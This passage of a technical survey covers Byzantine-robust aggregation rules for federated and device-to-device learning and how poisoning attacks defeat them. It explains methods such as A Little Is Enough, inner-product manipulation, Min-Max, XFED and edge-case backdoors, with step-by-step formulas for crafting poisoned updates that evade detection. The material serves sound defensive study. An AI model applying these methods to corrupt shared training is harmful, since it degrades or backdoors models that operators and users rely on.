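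The original proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which is not true when devices hold heterogeneous data. It further assumes that the noise in those updates is small compared with the true gradient. With 10 attackers among 100 devices, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient has to be below about 5 per cent of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as the model improves, but the noise may not, so the guarantee can lapse near the end of training.

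Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows as $dn^2$. A server with 1,000 clients computes 499,500 distances in each round. A phone with ten neighbours computes only 55, including those to its own model, but every phone in the network has to do this.

### What the analysis of Multi-Krum proves

Krum discards all but one update, even if nearly all are honest. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example with $m=4$, it averages the four honest values and returns 1.0875. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof that a slower version, which runs Krum repeatedly and removes the selected update each time, is robust. Practitioners adopted the faster version, which computes the scores once, although Blanchard and colleagues left open whether it is also robust.

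Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues analysed Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (February 2026) and call their result the first proof that it is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already given a weaker guarantee for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum, which bounds the error by the largest distance between any two honest updates instead of by their variance.

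The 2026 analysis starts by defining $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies Allouah and colleagues' inequality for a given rule. Earlier papers had proved that some $\kappa$ was large enough, which doesn't allow a fair comparison, since a rule can look bad merely because its proof was wasteful. The "optimal notion of robustness" in the paper's subtitle refers to this smallest value and does not mean that Multi-Krum is the optimal rule. For any $m$ up to $n-f$, Bareilles and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum satisfies

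$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(1+\sqrt{2})^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}.$$

The first term in the braces does not depend on $m$ and also applies to Krum, which is Multi-Krum with $m=1$. The second term falls as $m$ grows and, when attackers are rare, becomes smaller than the first once $m$ exceeds about 17 per cent of $n$. Beyond that point, averaging more updates improves the guarantee, which is best at $m = n-f$.

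They also prove that Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ cannot reach the floor of $f/(n-2f)$ if fewer than a third of the devices are Byzantine. Suppose that four honest devices send −1, 0, 0 and 0, and an attacker sends 0.99. The attacker's value is slightly closer to the zeros than −1 is, so Multi-Krum drops the honest −1 and averages the other four values to get about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. This error is about twice the one in the example that established the floor, so the squared error is about four times as large, with the same honest variance. In general, $\kappa^*$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$.

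The table compares the proved upper bounds on $\kappa$ with the lower bound that applies to every rule. Lower values are better. The figures for Krum refer to the later version.

| Rule | 1 attacker among 5 | 2 among 5 | 10 among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 | 36 | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 7.11 | 36 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 7.77 | 17.5 | 6.56 |
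| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | 4.43 | 17.3 | 2.62 |

Another result from Bareilles and colleagues shows that Krum's true coefficient is at least 1.2 with 10 attackers among 100, so the trimmed mean has the better worst case. The comparison with Multi-Krum remains open because Multi-Krum's coefficient is known only to lie between 0.5 and 2.62. Bareilles and colleagues leave tight bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians to later work.

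The middle column matters most for small neighbourhoods. With two attackers among five devices, the trimmed mean's guarantee allows an error of six times the standard deviation of the honest updates, and no rule can guarantee an error below 1.4 times. A rule can therefore be formally robust to any share of attackers below one half, yet offer little useful protection well before the share reaches that limit.

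### Bulyan

Krum scores updates by their distance from one another, which can be small even when one weight has changed a lot. Suppose a model has a million weights and honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each, so that two honest updates lie about 10 apart. If an attacker sends the honest average with 5 added to one weight, that update is only about 8.7 from each honest one. Krum would select it over the honest updates, even though one weight is off by about 500 times the normal variation.

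Bulyan adds a check on each weight to Krum. In the version described in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f-2$ low-scoring updates. For each weight, it then averages the $n-4f-2$ selected values closest to their median. *FedGraM* (2025) instead gives $n-2f$ updates selected and $n-4f$ values averaged. In both versions, the server excludes the $2f$ selected values farthest from the median for each weight.

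The extra protection requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so Bulyan needs at least seven updates to tolerate one attacker and cannot run on the five values in the example. A device that combines its own model with those of ten neighbours can tolerate two attackers with Bulyan, four with the original Krum and five with the trimmed mean. Rerunning Krum for each selection also multiplies the computation, although the server can reduce it by storing the distances between updates.

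### Limiting the size of an update

Norm clipping, which Shejwalkar and colleagues tested under the name of norm bounding, shrinks updates that are too long. With a limit $\tau$, it replaces $x_i$ with

$$x_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i \rVert}\right)$$

and then takes the mean. If $\tau = 1.5$, the honest values in the example stay the same and −20 becomes −1.5, so the mean is 0.57. The rule does not need $f$, computes one length per update, and caps each attacker's contribution to the average at $\tau/n$.

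Clipping is not $(f,\kappa)$-robust, however. If all four honest devices sent 1.0 and the attacker sent −1.5, the mean would be 0.5. The honest variance is zero, so no finite $\kappa$ would allow this error. The error depends on the clipping limit $\tau$ and the share of attackers, and it remains even when honest devices agree. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the error but may also shrink honest updates.

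Clipping's practical advantage is that the server can enforce it without comparing updates. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) describes RoFL, a system in which each device supplies a cryptographic proof that its update is below the limit.

### A device's own model as the reference

An honest device in a D2D network can trust its own update because it trained the model itself, whereas a server has no update it can trust. Several gossip rules therefore compare each received model with the recipient's own instead of looking for the centre of the whole group.

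Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, give a common form for such rules. If $z_i$ is device $i$'s model after local training and $W_{ij}$ is the weight it gives neighbour $j$, the device computes

$$w_i^{t+1} = z_i - s\,F\big(\{W_{ij},\, z_i - z_j\}_{j \in N_i}\big),$$

where $s$ is a step size. If $F$ simply adds up the weighted differences, this is ordinary gossip. A robust $F$ limits the effect of large differences. Gaucher and colleagues argue that robustly averaging the neighbours' models themselves gives a biased result on sparse networks with heterogeneous data. Their framework includes two earlier rules, ClippedGossip and Nearest Neighbour Averaging, as well as their own, CS+.

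ClippedGossip, or self-centred clipping, moves distant models closer before averaging. According to Raynal and Troncoso, a device with model $z_i$ and limit $\delta$ replaces a received model $z_j$ with

$$z_i + \min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\lVert z_j - z_i \rVert}\right)(z_j - z_i).$$

Suppose the device with value 1.0 receives the other four values from the example and sets $\delta = 0.2$. It keeps 0.9 and 1.15, moves 1.3 to 1.2, and moves −20 to 0.8. The average of all five values, including its own, is 1.01. The attacker still influences every round, but never more than a model at distance $\delta$ would. Choosing $\delta$ is difficult. Gaucher and colleagues object that the original scheme relies on information that devices do not have.

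In Nearest Neighbour Averaging, a device discards the $f$ received models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own. In the example, the device at 1.0 discards −20 and gets 1.0875, the exact honest average. For this averaging step, a lemma of Allouah and colleagues limits the squared error to $4f/(n-f)$ times the average squared distance between the honest models and the device's own. The error is thus at most 0.18 for the device at 1.0 and 0.26 for the device at 1.3. The guarantee is weaker for a device with unusual data because its own model is farther from the others.

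IOS (iterative outlier scissor) uses the device's own model less directly. The device averages all the models it holds, discards the received model farthest from that average (never its own), and repeats this until it has removed as many as it allows for. In the example, the first average is −3.13 and the farthest value is −20, so one step is enough. Gaucher and colleagues call the proven robustness of earlier methods for sparse networks, including IOS, suboptimal because the guarantees vanish as networks grow larger or less well connected.

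UBAR selects models in two stages, as *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. A device first keeps the neighbours' models closest to its own, and how many it keeps depends on the share of malicious neighbours it assumes. It then tests these models on data and averages the ones with a lower error than its own. Running the neighbours' models takes more computation than measuring distances.

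The second stage also favours neighbours whose data resemble the device's own. A city car with no pictures of snowploughs may reject a model that recognises them if that model does slightly worse on city streets. Fang and colleagues ran a simulation without attacks in which each device had only three of the ten digit classes. The worst device misclassified 42 per cent of test images under UBAR, compared with 10 per cent under plain averaging.

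A device's own model is a useful reference, but it does not protect as well as a trusted server. Gaucher and colleagues put the standard limit for peer-to-peer networks at one third Byzantine devices, compared with one half when there is a trusted server, even if every device is connected to every other.

### BALANCE

Nearest Neighbour Averaging, IOS and UBAR all need an estimate of how many neighbours are malicious, which a device on the move can hardly know. Fang and colleagues designed BALANCE to avoid this. A device accepts neighbour $j$'s model in round $t$ only if

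$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-c\,\lambda(t)}\, \lVert z_i \rVert .$$

The limit is a fraction of the length of the device's own model. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the initial fraction, and $c$ sets how quickly it falls as the function $\lambda(t)$ grows during training, for example as $t/T$. (Fang and colleagues write $\kappa$ for $c$, but their $\kappa$ is unrelated to the robustness coefficient.) The limit tightens because honest models should move closer together as training proceeds.

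The device then averages the accepted models and adds this average, weighted by $1-\alpha$, to its own model, weighted by $\alpha$, as in the update that Perin and colleagues propose for 6G. BALANCE requires only one distance computation per neighbour and no messages beyond those of ordinary gossip.

In most of their experiments, Fang and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.3$, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the limit falls over training from 30 per cent of the model's length to 11 per cent. At the start, the device with value 1.0 accepts 0.9, 1.15 and 1.3, rejects −20, and moves to 1.06. If the same values arrived at the end of training, it would accept only 0.9 and reject the honest neighbours at 1.15 and 1.3. A larger $\gamma$ would accept them but also accept an attacker at the same distance. Even with the default settings, malicious neighbours that stay just inside the limit can move a device's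 model by up to 15 per cent of its length in the first round. Raynal and Troncoso argue that every distance-based rule faces this trade-off, because a rule that lets devices learn from one another must allow manipulation of the same order of magnitude as that learning.

Fang and colleagues prove that each honest device's model approaches the neighbourhood of the best model if the error function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped). For other smooth error functions, they prove that the model approaches a flat region of the function. They assume that devices have identically distributed data and that the honest devices stay connected to one another when the malicious ones are removed. Neither bound includes the number of malicious neighbours.

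These theorems show that BALANCE limits harm, but not that using it is better than training alone. Both bounds contain a term proportional to $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ that does not shrink with more training. The term disappears if $\alpha = 1$, but then the device ignores its neighbours. Evidence that cooperation helps must therefore come from experiments.

In the main experiment, Fang and colleagues simulated 20 devices with ten neighbours each. Four devices were malicious, and about 80 per cent of each device's training images came from one digit class. The table gives the error rate of the worst honest device on MNIST. Random guessing gives an error rate of about 90 per cent, and training without the other devices gave 29 per cent.

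| Rule | No attack | Corrupted input features | Attack on trimmed mean | Attack adapted to BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% | 15% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 49% | 81% | 87% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 45% | 63% | 66% |
| UBAR | 14% | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| Self-centred clipping | 10% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

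BALANCE's error stayed at 10 or 11 per cent under all seven attacks in this experiment, and a backdoor succeeded on only 1 per cent of the targeted images. On clothing images, smartphone motion data and photographs of faces, its error stayed within three percentage points of its attack-free value. When each device had a 20 per cent chance of dropping out of any round, which is closer to conditions on a radio network, the error was 11 to 12 per cent. When each device held only three classes of digit, the error reached 14 per cent under attack. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE also withstood the adapted attack when 80 per cent of the devices were malicious.

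The comparison may be unfair to self-centred clipping. Fang and colleagues describe the rule as limiting a received model's length to that of the device's own model, whereas Raynal and Troncoso's formula limits the distance between the two models. A limit on length alone is much weaker, because a model of normal length can point in the opposite direction.

The adapted attack was also only one of many possible attacks. The attacker knew the full aggregation rule and added small changes to honest models, but could not change the links between devices. In a further test on three random networks, Fang and colleagues found that attacks generally did more harm when a larger share of links joined malicious devices to honest ones.

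## How poisoned updates get through robust rules

A robust rule has to accept some disagreement between honest updates, so an attacker's update will usually get through if it lies no farther out than the honest ones. Honest errors point in many directions and largely cancel when a rule averages them, but attackers can all push in the most harmful direction in every round.

### Two attackers among seven devices

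Suppose five honest devices send gradients of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for one weight. Their average is 0.1, so training should lower the weight slightly. Two attackers who want the weight to rise both send −0.3. This is an ordinary value, closer to the honest average than one honest device's −0.6.

| Rule | How it reaches its result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average | Mean of the five honest values | 0.10 |
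| Plain mean | Mean of all seven values | −0.01 |
| Median | Fourth of the seven sorted values | −0.20 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=2$ | Drops −0.6, one −0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, then averages −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.13 |
| Krum, $f=2$ | Selects an attacker, whose score is 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | Averages −0.6, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.26 |

The plain mean barely moves the weight, while the robust rules move it clearly in the wrong direction. The median and the trimmed mean discard high honest values to match the low values they discard. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. The two attackers send identical updates, so each scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The best honest update, −0.2, scores 0.11, so Krum selects an attacker's update.

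None of this breaks a proved guarantee. The honest values have a variance of 0.232. At that variance, the trimmed mean's coefficient allows an error of up to 1.24, and the actual error is 0.23. With two attackers among seven devices and this much spread, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.39. The honest average is only 0.1 above zero, so no rule can guarantee a result with the correct sign.

The plain mean is still more dangerous than a robust rule because it doesn't limit the damage from extreme values, but a patient attacker may not need extreme values.

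Larger models make harmful updates easier to hide. In the earlier example with a million weights, two honest updates lie about 10 apart. If their errors are independent, each lies about 7 from the average, or about 0.007 per weight. An attacker can take the honest average and shift every weight by 0.007 in the harmful direction. The result also lies about 7 from the average and 10 from each honest update, and no single weight looks unusual. But it has moved 7 in the harmful direction, a thousand times the 0.007 that an honest update typically strays that way.

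### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this principle. For each weight $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and all send

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

Attackers can subtract the shift as well as add it. They choose the number $z$, which sets the size of the shift, so that their value is likely to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 devices, 26 values make a majority, so the attackers need two honest devices with values even farther out. If the honest values follow a bell curve, $z = 1.75$ leaves about 4 per cent of them, or two in 50, beyond the attackers' value.

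The attackers can estimate the mean and spread of other devices' updates without access to them. They train honestly on their own devices and calculate both from the results, which works if their data resemble everyone else's.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 20 per cent of the devices were malicious and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan, 45 per cent under a trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging. These must be relative falls, since the model's accuracy was only 59.6 per cent without an attack. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5 per cent of the devices were malicious.

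Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the devices shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues point out that this is no reason to give up robust rules, because the attackers could have one device send an extreme value in case the server uses plain averaging.

For ten attackers among 51 devices, the formula gives a $z$ of only about 0.5, but the attackers in the experiment used twice that. The derivation therefore underestimates the shift that can get through, at least for these rules and this small network.

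### Reversing the direction of training

Most guarantees limit the distance between a rule's output and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that direction matters more. Gradient descent makes progress only if the output points broadly the same way as the true gradient, which means that their inner product is positive. In their attack, inner-product manipulation, every attacker sends the honest average reversed and rescaled:

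$$-\varepsilon\,\bar g .$$

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes both 2019 attacks as $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is the honest mean, $a$ is the harmful direction and $\zeta$ is the size of the shift. In *A Little Is Enough*, $a$ is the negative of each weight's standard deviation, and in inner-product manipulation it is $-\bar g$. The −0.3 in the seven-device example fits both forms because it is 0.83 standard deviations below the honest mean and also −3 times that mean.

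The most effective size for $\varepsilon$ depends on the aggregation rule. A large $\varepsilon$ works well against the median because the attackers' values need to be at least as extreme as the lowest honest value. Krum would reject such updates, but a small $\varepsilon$ works against it because the reversed updates stay close to the honest ones and attackers sending identical updates improve each other's scores.

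Xie and colleagues proved that attackers can reverse the median, on average, once the true gradient is small compared with the noise. With 12 attackers among 25 devices, this is possible when every component of the gradient is below about 29 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. The model is most exposed to this late in training, which is also when Krum's original guarantee lapses.

In their simulations on CIFAR-10, 12 of 25 devices attacked the median and 11 of 25 attacked Krum. The median failed at every positive $\varepsilon$ they tried, and training stalled at $\varepsilon = 0$, when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed at values up to 1 but withstood large ones. This explains why Krum had passed an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the attackers sent a reversed but very long gradient. The simulations used the largest number of attackers that each rule allows,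 so they show that the rules can fail within their stated limits but provide little evidence about small groups of attackers.

### Searching for the most harmful update

The two formulas above fix the shape of the attack in advance. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, five years before Fang's team proposed BALANCE, instead treated each round as an optimisation problem. Let $s$ be a list of signs that records whether each weight would rise or fall without an attack. If $w$ is the model that the rule would then produce and $w'$ is the model it produces under attack, the attackers choose their updates to maximise

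$$s^{\top}(w - w') .$$

This rewards them for moving each weight against the direction in which it was heading.

For Krum, the attackers start from the last global model and move every weight by $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. They begin with a large $\lambda$ and halve it until Krum would select the result. The other attackers send near-copies of this update to help it get selected. For the median and trimmed mean, the best attack is simpler. If a weight was about to rise, the attackers send values just below the lowest honest one, and if it was about to fall, they send values just above the highest.

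The table gives error rates for neural networks with 20 attackers among 100 devices. The attackers knew either the models on all 100 devices or only those on their own.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, own models | Digits, all models | Tissue images, no attack | Tissue images, own models | Tissue images, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% | 17% | 69% | 69% |
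| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

False labels did far less damage on the digits, with error rates of 10, 7 and 16 per cent for the three rules. An attacker in a D2D network sees its neighbours' models, so its knowledge falls between the two levels in the table.

The model's training error also keeps falling during the attack, though to a higher level than it would otherwise reach, so a server that restores an older model only after a sudden rise in error would not respond. However, attackers do benefit from knowing the aggregation rule. In a test with a simpler classifier, updates designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error unchanged at 14 per cent.

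Shejwalkar and Houmansadr removed this dependence in 2021 with the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, which they published in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. The attackers pick a harmful direction $p$, for example the reverse of the honest average, and send $\bar g + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that still looks normal. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the condition for Min-Max as

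$$\max_i \lVert \bar g + \gamma p - g_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert ,$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are honest updates. The malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates instead, and allows no more than the largest such sum for an honest one.

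In the seven-device example, the honest values furthest apart are −0.6 and 0.8, so both attacks can use values as low as −0.6. The median stays at −0.2 and the trimmed mean falls to −0.23. Krum now returns −0.6, twice as far below zero as before, because it selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and the two attackers and one honest device all send −0.6.

When 20 per cent of clients were malicious and had no access to honest clients' updates, attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that were not tailored to the aggregation rule reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 44.5 percentage points. *A Little Is Enough* reduced it by 30.0 points and the 2019 optimisation attack by 11.8. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tailored their attacks to the rule, but this increased the largest reduction only slightly, to 45.6 points.

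They also proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie farthest along it. This addresses the weakness because attackers who all push one way create unusual variation in that direction. On the same task, the defence cut the worst loss from 36.8 to 6.1 points, even counting an attack designed against it. Its guarantee of removing poisoned updates assumes that honest updates come from one distribution. On handwriting data that differed between clients, it clearly helped only when the attackers could not see the honest updates.

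### Small biases add up

A rule can keep the error small in each round and still let training go badly wrong. Suppose the loss is $F(w) = \mu w^2/2$, with its minimum at $w = 0$ and gradient $\mu w$. If attackers manage to subtract a constant $b$ from the aggregated gradient, training no longer stops at 0. It stops where $\mu w - b = 0$, at $w = b/\mu$, and the excess loss there is

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{b}{\mu}\right)^2 = \frac{b^2}{2\mu} .$$

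With $b = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the weight ends up at 2. If $\mu$ is smaller, the loss is flatter, and the same bias moves the model farther before the honest gradients are large enough to offset it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this affects every rule that ignores the past. If a fraction $\delta$ of the devices is Byzantine and honest gradients have noise variance $\sigma^2$, there are bowl-shaped problems on which the excess loss stays at least proportional to

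$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training continues. The simple calculation gives the same form if the attackers can sustain a bias of about $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$. The result covers Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians, and it holds even when all honest devices draw their data from the same distribution.

A rule that looks at each round separately, without tracking which device sent which update, cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest device that happens to draw an unusual batch of examples, because one round does not contain enough information. The honest device may send −0.3 in one round and 0.6 in the next, while the attacker sends something like −0.3 every time.

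### Worker momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that each device send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. This is worker momentum. If $g_i^t$ is device $i$'s gradient in round $t$, it sends

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\, m_i^{t-1} .$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, the newest gradient has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and so on. Random errors cancel over the rounds, but a constant bias does not. If the model changes slowly and the errors in different rounds are independent, the variance of the honest messages falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of its value without averaging. For $\beta = 0.9$ that is about 5 per cent, so the standard deviation falls to about 23 per cent.

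Suppose all the disagreement in the seven-device example comes from such noise. With $\beta = 0.9$, the honest messages might be −0.06, 0.03, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.26. The attackers' −0.3 now lies 3.6 standard deviations below the honest mean, compared with 0.83 before. The median returns 0.03, the trimmed mean returns 0.02, and Krum selects either 0.03 or 0.17, two honest messages with equal scores. All the rules again lower the weight, which is the correct direction.

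Attackers can respond by sending values closer to the honest ones. If both attackers send −0.06, Krum selects that value and still pushes the weight the wrong way, but by a tenth as much as when Min-Max led it to −0.6. More momentum would narrow the gap further but slow the response to changes in the true gradient.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges again when momentum is combined with any rule that meets their definition of robustness. They call their approach the first provably robust method for the standard form of the problem. They also proposed centred clipping, a rule that limits how far each message can lie from a reference point such as the previous aggregate. Without momentum, this rule also lost a good deal of accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*.

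The proof requires the same devices to stay Byzantine throughout. If different devices can attack in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. In a system with a server, registering participants would meet the proof's requirement. The requirement is harder to meet when a car encounters new neighbours every few minutes and some of them may return under new identities. Momentum also removes only random noise, not lasting differences between local datasets.

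Later attackers took momentum into account. Yue and colleagues describe relocated orthogonal perturbation, in which the attackers estimate the direction of the honest devices' combined momentum and add a component at right angles to it. The malicious update steers training sideways round after round, whereas a defence might notice an update that opposed the direction of training. When they compared attacks and defences, every defence failed against at least one attack. They then combined several defences and designed a new attack that did 5 to 15 per cent more damage than existing ones.

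### Attacks that need less knowledge or coordination

The attacks of 2019 to 2021 work best when the attackers know the honest updates and agree on what to send. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, assumes an attacker with no training data. It overhears the models that honest devices send by radio and builds its own from them. In a system with a server, the attacker can do this only if the links are unencrypted or their encryption is broken, but this condition does not apply between D2D neighbours.

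The attacker measures the similarity between every pair of overheard models and represents the results as a graph, with models as nodes. A graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and rebuilds it, then produces an altered set of similarities. The attacker trains it to raise the global model's loss while keeping the poisoned model close to the global model. The attacker then separates the overheard models into their similarities and their remaining content, and combines that content with the altered similarities to produce a poisoned model made almost entirely from honest models' content.

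In simulations with five honest devices and one attacker, the global model's accuracy fluctuated around 82 per cent on handwritten digits, 81 per cent on clothing images and 25 per cent on CIFAR-10. Training without an attack reached about 96 per cent in the example Li and colleagues show. The attacker's model was closer to the global model than the honest models were, so a server that removed the most distant model would have removed an honest one. As the number of overheard devices rose from 3 to 25, average accuracy fell by a further 11 to 16 per cent, depending on the dataset.

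These results are limited evidence against robust aggregation. The server took a plain average of all the models, and the detection test measured only distance to the global model. The trained models were support vector machines, which are much simpler than neural networks. The experiments show that overheard models are enough to construct a harmful update that is close to the global model, but they do not measure how much of the harm would get past a median or trimmed mean.

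Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed the need for coordination. In their scenario, malware infects many phones and each copy works alone, without contacting other copies or a control server. An infected phone trains an honest model $\phi$ on its own data and sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert} = \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\lVert\phi\rVert}\right)\phi ,$$

which is the honest model with every weight scaled by the same factor. (This $\mu$ is the length of the shift and unrelated to the curvature above.) To choose $\mu$, the phone looks at how much the global model has changed between past rounds. For each weight, it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and it uses the length of the resulting list as $\mu$. The idea is that global models move from round to round by about as much as honest models differ from one another.

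The attackers push the model in the same direction without communicating, because they all start from the same global model and so have similar values of $\phi$. A gossip network has no common global model, but a malicious device there could measure the differences between its neighbours' models directly.

Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with older attacks, which also gives some idea of how well the older ones still work. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious. FLAME is a newer defence that clusters the updates and drops outliers, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

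| Rule | Accuracy without attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang and colleagues' attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87% | 39 | 72 | 22 | 24 | 77 |
| Median | 82% | 19 | 35 | 20 | 19 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 80% | 39 | 52 | 16 | 17 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 82% | 22 | 13 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| FLAME | 84% | 62 | not tested | 28 | 28 | 68 |
| FLTrust | 80% | 9 | not tested | 8 | 7 | 9 |

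XFED reduces accuracy under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum about as much as older attacks do, though some of those do more damage. It needs much less knowledge than they do, and it also breaks several newer filters. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by 79 points under FLAME, compared with 12 under the median and 13 under Multi-Krum. It broke FLAME and four other recent defences on that dataset with only five per cent of clients malicious. The accuracy figures are averages over the last tenth of training, so high accuracy early in the run does not mask a later collapse.

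FLTrust was the only defence that consistently limited the damage, but it needs trusted data. Without such data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious. They also disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues, who consider plain averaging good enough for real services. The experiments by Mouri and colleagues do not settle that dispute, because they start at 1 per cent malicious clients, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates. The main disagreement is over whether malware could infect a fifth of the participants.

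Clustering can fail because attackers often resemble one another more than honest devices do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnCAgg* that honest updates may be so scattered that a clustering rule treats them as outliers, while carefully crafted malicious updates form a dense group that the rule accepts. They also warn that attackers may behave honestly in some rounds to build a good reputation. The share of poisoned updates then changes from round to round, so a rule that always removes a fixed number will miss some poisoned updates or discard honest ones.

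### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest updates partly counteract attacks on overall accuracy, because a worse model makes larger errors on honest data, and these produce stronger gradients against the attack. A backdoor on a rare input avoids most of this correction. If no honest device has pictures of a particular unusual vehicle, no honest gradient directly corrects the model when it starts to misclassify that vehicle.

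*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which make a model fail on inputs that seem easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. The paper demonstrated them in models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, although the attacker had to tune each attack carefully.

Distance tests are poorly suited to finding these backdoors. A malicious device can train on plenty of ordinary data and a few mislabelled rare examples, so most of its update comes from honest training. According to Li and colleagues, the edge-case attack also pulls the device's model back towards the global model during training. The remaining change is small compared with the normal differences between devices, but it points the same way in every round. In the earlier formula, $\mu$ is close to zero because the honest loss is almost flat in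 that direction, so a small bias can move the model far.

The backdoor attack Neurotoxin, as Yue and colleagues describe it, deliberately changes only the weights that honest updates alter least, so honest training is slow to overwrite its changes.

Backdoors with an ordinary trigger can also hide within the normal spread of honest updates. Baruch and colleagues trained a model to classify any image with a bright square in one corner as class 0, and kept every weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. With 12 attackers among 51 devices, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81 per cent under the trimmed mean, 84 per cent under Bulyan and 95 per cent under Krum. Plain averaging diluted the malicious updates, and the success rate was 7 per cent. Under the robust rules, accuracy on normal images fell from 59.6 per cent to between 52 and 56 per cent, a drop that an operator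 training a new model might not recognise as damage.

Backdoors are also hard to detect by examining the finished model instead of the updates. *Attack of the Tails* proves that a model fully robust to backdoors would also have to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. That problem was unsolved when the paper was published. The paper also proves that an efficient procedure is unlikely to detect a backdoor in the general case. A defender who knows what the trigger might be can still test for it, but if the trigger is a rare input, the test requires an example of it, and possibly no honest device has one.

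## Attacks that use a device's place in the network

A robust aggregation rule works only if the share of malicious updates stays within a limit. When a server aggregates the updates, this limit applies to the network as a whole. In D2D learning it applies to each neighbourhood separately, so an attacker who knows the links can look for neighbourhoods where malicious updates exceed it.

### Local majorities

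Suppose 10 per cent of devices are malicious, scattered at random, and each device has five neighbours. The chance that at least three of the five are malicious is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5 = 0.0081+0.00045+0.00001 = 0.00856 .$$

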